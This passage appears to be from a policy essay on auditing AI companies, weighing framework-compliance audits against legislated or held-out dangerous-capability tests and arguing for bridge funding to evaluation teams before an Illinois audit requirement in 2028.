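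It would be much easier to certify that a company had followed its own safety framework. The auditor could check whether the company ran the tests it had promised and whether the right people saw the results before release. This would be worth doing because it would expose broken promises, but it would require ordinary auditing skills more than new research. It could also lead companies to promise fewer and vaguer tests, because each demanding test they commit to gives them another way to fail the audit.

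A legislature could avoid this by naming the tests that every company must pass. Doing so would guarantee demand for those tests, but companies would have a strong reason to train their models on them, and the results would soon mean less. A better rule might list the dangers that an audit must cover, such as hacking and deception, and require the auditor to include some tests that the company hasn't seen. Somebody would have to keep writing new tests, and the audit fees could pay for that work.

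Illinois won't require an audit until 2028, and many current charitable grants will have run out by then. An evaluation team whose grant ends in early 2027 would have to survive for at least a year before the law created demand for its work. Bridge funding would be more useful here than in many other fields, because the funder would know roughly when that demand would begin.
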